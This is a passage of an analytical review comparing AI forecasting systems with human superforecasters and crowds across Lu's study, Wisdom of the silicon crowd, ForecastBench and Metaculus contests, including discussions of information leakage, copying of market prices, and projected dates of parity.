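They therefore ran a live test in August 2025. On 64 prediction markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 and the market price 0.1111, but the difference is too small to be conclusive with so few questions. No superforecasters took part, so the live test supports the system's general ability but does not confirm that it matches them. On a larger retrospective set, with forecasts at five dates for each of 322 markets, the system scored worse than the market price, at 0.1258 to 0.1106.

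Some of the system's accuracy on ForecastBench came from human judgement. For questions taken from prediction markets, it received the current price, which improved its score on those questions from 0.085 to 0.075. Using the price is a sensible way to forecast, but it makes matching humans less impressive. Good Judgment Inc., which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, described a similar case in *Not So Fast*. The Financial Times tested an AI system on past interest-rate decisions, with controls for leakage. The system matched the market but, according to its own output, had relied heavily on market prices.

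### How well Lu guarded against leakage

Lu wrote that her test "does not suffer from contamination". That is close to true of how the questions were chosen. They resolved an average of 38 days after the forecast, so the answer would normally have been known by 2025, whether it was yes or no.

The news is a greater concern. For the main set, Lu collected articles after the event and used a date filter, which can't exclude later edits to an old article or hindsight in how articles were ranked. She avoided both problems in the second set by collecting the news on the day each question opened. In one place her paper gives the main set's filter date as the day each question opened, and in another as the day it closed, but this matters little because questions stayed open for only 24 hours.

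No model's score changed by more than 0.012 between the two sets, and the average change was almost zero. If leaked news had revealed many answers in the main set, the models should have done clearly worse on the second, so leakage on that scale is unlikely. Less leakage could have gone unnoticed, however. The difference between o3's two scores has a standard error of about 0.018, so leaked news could have improved its main score by 0.03, more than twice its lead over the crowd's score of 0.149.

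The comparison also assumes that the two sets were equally hard. The experts, who forecast live and so had no leaked news, had a better mean score on the second set than on the main set. If the second set was easier, the models should have improved too, and the fact that they didn't would be weak evidence of leakage in the main set. But the experts' improvement is only about one standard error. Readers worried about leaked news can use o3's score on the second set, 0.1375, which is less certain because the sample is smaller.

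Even if the news given to a model contains no leaked answers, the model may have learned them in training. The latest stated training cutoff among Lu's models was July 1, 2024, three days before the main question set began. o3's cutoff was May 31, about five weeks before the main set and four months before the second. The second set therefore gives o3 the buffer that Paleka and colleagues recommend, and o3 scored about the same on both sets, which is mildly reassuring. Their stricter standard uses a model's release date instead of its cutoff. Only the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet meets that standard on both sets, with scores of 0.1947 and 0.1891. The four best models all came out in 2025, after the questions had resolved. Late release alone did not produce good scores, since the DeepSeek and Qwen models also came out in 2025 and did about as well as GPT-4o or worse.

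Lu's paper does not include a run in which o3 answers the same questions without any news, which could have tested whether the model remembered the outcomes. If o3 had scored nearly as well without the articles as with them, memory would have been a likely explanation. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper on models that interpret central-bank statements, describes a similar check, in which the model receives only a date and has to answer a question about something it could know only from later text.

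## Live tests against people: Schoenegger et al., ForecastBench and Metaculus

Live tests avoid information leakage, because the models forecast before anyone knows the outcome. People can forecast the same questions at the same time, which makes the comparison fairer than Lu's. Skilled forecasters clearly outperformed the models in such tests until the middle of 2025. In 2026 the best AI systems did about as well as skilled forecasters.

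### Twelve models against a crowd

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) was an early live test of a crowd of language models against a crowd of people. It used 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Within 48 hours of each question opening, the researchers asked twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several small open-weight models, for three forecasts each. They compared the median of all the models' answers with the median forecast of the tournament's human entrants, 925 of whom made at least one forecast.

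The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19, with a *p*-value of 0.85. This is weak evidence that they were equally accurate, because a test with 31 questions could detect only a very large difference. Based on the spread of the scores, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.07 in the models' favour to about 0.09 in the people's. The test also treated the two sets of scores as independent, although both crowds had answered the same questions, which probably made it less precise.

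Schoenegger and colleagues then added an equivalence test, which they had not planned in advance, to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than a chosen margin. They set the margin at 0.081 Brier points, and the data narrowly ruled out anything larger. But the human crowd scored about 0.19, so a model crowd could have scored 0.27, worse than answering 50% every time, and still fallen within the margin. The researchers called the margin wide. They did establish a more modest result, that the median of the models beat the 50% strategy (*p* = 0.026).

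The human benchmark was also easier to beat than the figure of 925 forecasters suggests, because the researchers recorded the crowd's forecast soon after each question opened, when probably only a fraction of those people had answered it. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used a harder benchmark, the price on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. He gave 15 newer models resolved questions and no news. The models were substantially less accurate than the market, even when he used the price from each model's training cutoff date so that the market had no later information than the model.

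In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues gave two models the median human forecast and let them revise their own. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, but averaging each model's first forecast with the human one produced more accurate forecasts. A model given a crowd's forecast can therefore score well without adding much to it, and this became the main dispute over ForecastBench.

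### How ForecastBench works

In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a program draws up a new set of questions about future events every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which the program writes from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The other half are "market questions", taken from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For these, most entrants also receive the crowd's forecast or market price from the day the program drew up the set, ten days before forecasts are due.

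In July 2024 the researchers put 200 of the questions to superforecasters and to members of the public. The best model scored 0.122, level with the public's 0.121 but well behind the superforecasters' 0.096, even though it had seen the crowd forecasts. The superforecasters' lead over the model was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). Until a market question resolved, the researchers scored each forecast by its distance from the latest market price, which helped anyone who stayed close to the market.

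Models released later faced different questions from those the superforecasters had answered, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, began adjusting for difficulty. For dataset questions it uses what statisticians call a two-way fixed effects model:

$$b_{ij} = a_i + d_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *b* is the squared error of forecaster *i* on question *j*, *a* is the forecaster's general level of error, *d* is the question's difficulty and *e* is whatever remains. If every forecaster does badly on a question, its estimated *d* is high. For market questions, the institute sets *d* to the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster's adjusted score is the average of *b* − *d*, which the institute shifts back to a familiar scale. Dataset and market questions count equally in the overall score.

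For example, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that on the 57 of the superforecasters' market questions that had resolved by August 2026, their median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, which means they had beaten the market.

### From a human lead to parity

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts since 2024, so their score's change from 0.096 to 0.081 does not mean they had improved. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered no questions in common, so the institute could compare them only through other models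 that had answered some of each set.

By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several systems from that of the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company whose program writes sub-questions, searches for news and combines several models. The *p*-value for the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, compared with between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The evidence for Cassi's system is stronger than for the others because it also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

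### The disputes over ForecastBench

Good Judgment, the superforecasting company, objected a week later that the race had "ended two years ago". The institute was comparing the newest AI systems with forecasts people had made only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment added that those people had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate.

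The institute had already conceded that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The difficulty adjustment answers part of the objection, since it is meant to make forecasters from different years comparable. It would fail if the market were easier to beat on some kinds of question and the superforecasters had received more of those. Dominus found that forecasters in general do better relative to the market when its price is uncertain, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006. No adjustment can show whether superforecasters have improved since 2024, or how much better they would have done as a team.

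Only new human forecasts can settle that. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Alexander's November 19 essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), draws on conversations with people at the institute and still cites the July post for the claim that AI equals top humans.

It was fair to object that the benchmark compared GPT-4.5, a single model, with the median of a group, here 39 people. The objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which combines models.

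The most serious doubt is whether models are copying the market prices they are given. The institute disclosed in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. On 26 of 122 questions, the model gave the exact price. Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the leading systems of 2026 were doing the same "with extra steps".

Dominus did much of that checking, on 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The calculation compares entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, not, as the essay says, with the price they were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, so the 442 lost to a slightly tougher standard than the essay describes.

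Ordinary models forecast much better when they see the market price. On the benchmark's newer scale, higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's own plain models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

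Cassi's system therefore did more than copy the market price. Its average squared error was 0.022 lower than that of the fresher price, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Dominus argues that the correction for 527 tests need not apply to Cassi or the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That holds for the superforecasters, but the institute had named Cassi because it already led on much of the same data, so some of its lead may be luck. Cassi may also start from the market price and improve on it, as at least some superforecasters did. If so, a tie on market questions shows that the two are about equally good at correcting a market, but not how they would compare on questions without one.

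Good Judgment also doubts that market questions require much judgement. One of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. According to Dominus's figures, half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little to forecast.

### Metaculus' contests and the test of o3

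Metaculus avoids using an old human baseline by recruiting its Pros afresh for each contest. In 2024, its paired comparisons put the bots about ten points behind the Pros. It then continued these comparisons, now with ten bots on the team, and hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

| Contest | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
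| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer interval comes from the *p*-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) reported for Metaculus in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

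The contest in the second quarter of 2025 comes closest to a direct test of Lu's conclusion because it included o3. Metaculus ran a simple bot that gave o3 news from AskNews and a single prompt, collected five forecasts and combined them, much as Lu had done. This bot finished second of 96, and the winner also used o3 for one of its five forecasts. Metaculus's bot was one of two o3 bots on the ten-bot team, but the team lost heavily. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually on the 93 shared questions, all ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, and Metaculus's o3 bot came 11th.

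So Lu was probably right that o3 trailed expert forecasters, even though her own figures did not show it. The conditions somewhat favoured the Pros, who had two days for each question while the bots had two hours. The Pros could also read and discuss one another's forecasts, so the results of the ten who finished above o3 are not independent. The contest included numerical and multiple-choice questions, while all of Lu's were yes-or-no. On the 55 yes-or-no questions the bot team did better, but its score was still −14.8.

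The new question types may explain why the bots seemed to lose ground after 2024. Metaculus also thought the Pros had improved with practice as a team. The bots were improving as well. One that ran on GPT-4o throughout fell from 4th of 55 in the summer of 2024 to 82nd of 96 a year later, as better ones overtook it.

The gap between the Pros and the bots almost closed in spring 2026. Metaculus reported that the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Good Judgment had written in July that the Pros were beating AI in every contest "by a large margin". That claim was out of date by September 2, when Wilson (2026) published the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

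The pooled score for the two 2026 contests is about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. The interval rules out a lead for the Pros anywhere near as large as in 2024 or 2025, but not a small one. This result applies to questions that resolve within a few months, the only kind Metaculus asked.

Individual Pros kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in the spring, and four of ten did in the summer. The best spring bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, so combining bots removed most of the deficit. People who can already read each other's forecasts probably gain less from taking a median. But adding weak bots lowers a team's score. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

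Lu tested single models with one prompt, and there is much less evidence that those have caught up. Metaculus concluded in mid-2025 that the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold, because its own simple bots kept finishing near the top. But in spring 2026, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten. Metaculus also ranked 65 of these simple bots against one another. The one using GPT-5.1 came first with 11.32 points per question, and the one using o3, by then a year old, came fourth with 8.46, a difference well within the margin of error. If a newer model in the same simple scaffold gained so little, much of the bots' progress against the Pros probably came from better scaffolds.

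The Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots, shows a similar split. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in the spring of 2026, behind more than half of the people who had answered most of the questions. A bot from Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that in late August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he has since changed his mind.

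### Projections of parity

Lu expected models to reach the superforecasters' level before May 2027, which suggests that she meant the experts' median score of 0.0225 rather than their mean of 0.1573. On her main set, a straight line from the score of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to that of o3, released in April 2025, falls by about 0.057 a year. It passes the mean in late 2024 and would reach the median in about April 2027.

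A linear trend is unlikely to continue down to 0.0225. To average that score, a forecaster who was equally confident every time would have to give 85% to the right answer on every question, including ones like whether Tesla's shares would close above roughly their current price. The experts scored far worse than that. AI systems could match the best people in every contest of 2027 and still miss Lu's target, so the 2026 results neither confirm nor refute her date.

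The institute's projection used a sounder target, the superforecasters' own adjusted score. In October 2025 it estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 points a year and, if that pace held, would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute presented this as evidence in an argument between Nate Silver, who had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and Tyler Cowen, Lu's adviser, who expected it to take one or two.

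The July 2026 announcement came four months before the projection's central date and well inside its interval. But it used a looser standard, since a system becomes statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters before its score equals theirs. The projection was also based on models with basic prompts and no news, while the systems that reached parity had news and elaborate scaffolds. On dataset questions, the institute had projected June 2026, and AI systems matched the superforecasters in May. The superforecasters were more cautious. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median prediction in a survey the institute published in February 2026 was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028.

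Alexander estimated that ordinary chatbots lag specialised systems by about six months, and he expected the chatbots to match top humans by the end of 2026. That looks optimistic given Metaculus' spring results, in which its best simple bot finished outside the top ten bots and nine of the ten Pros beat every bot.
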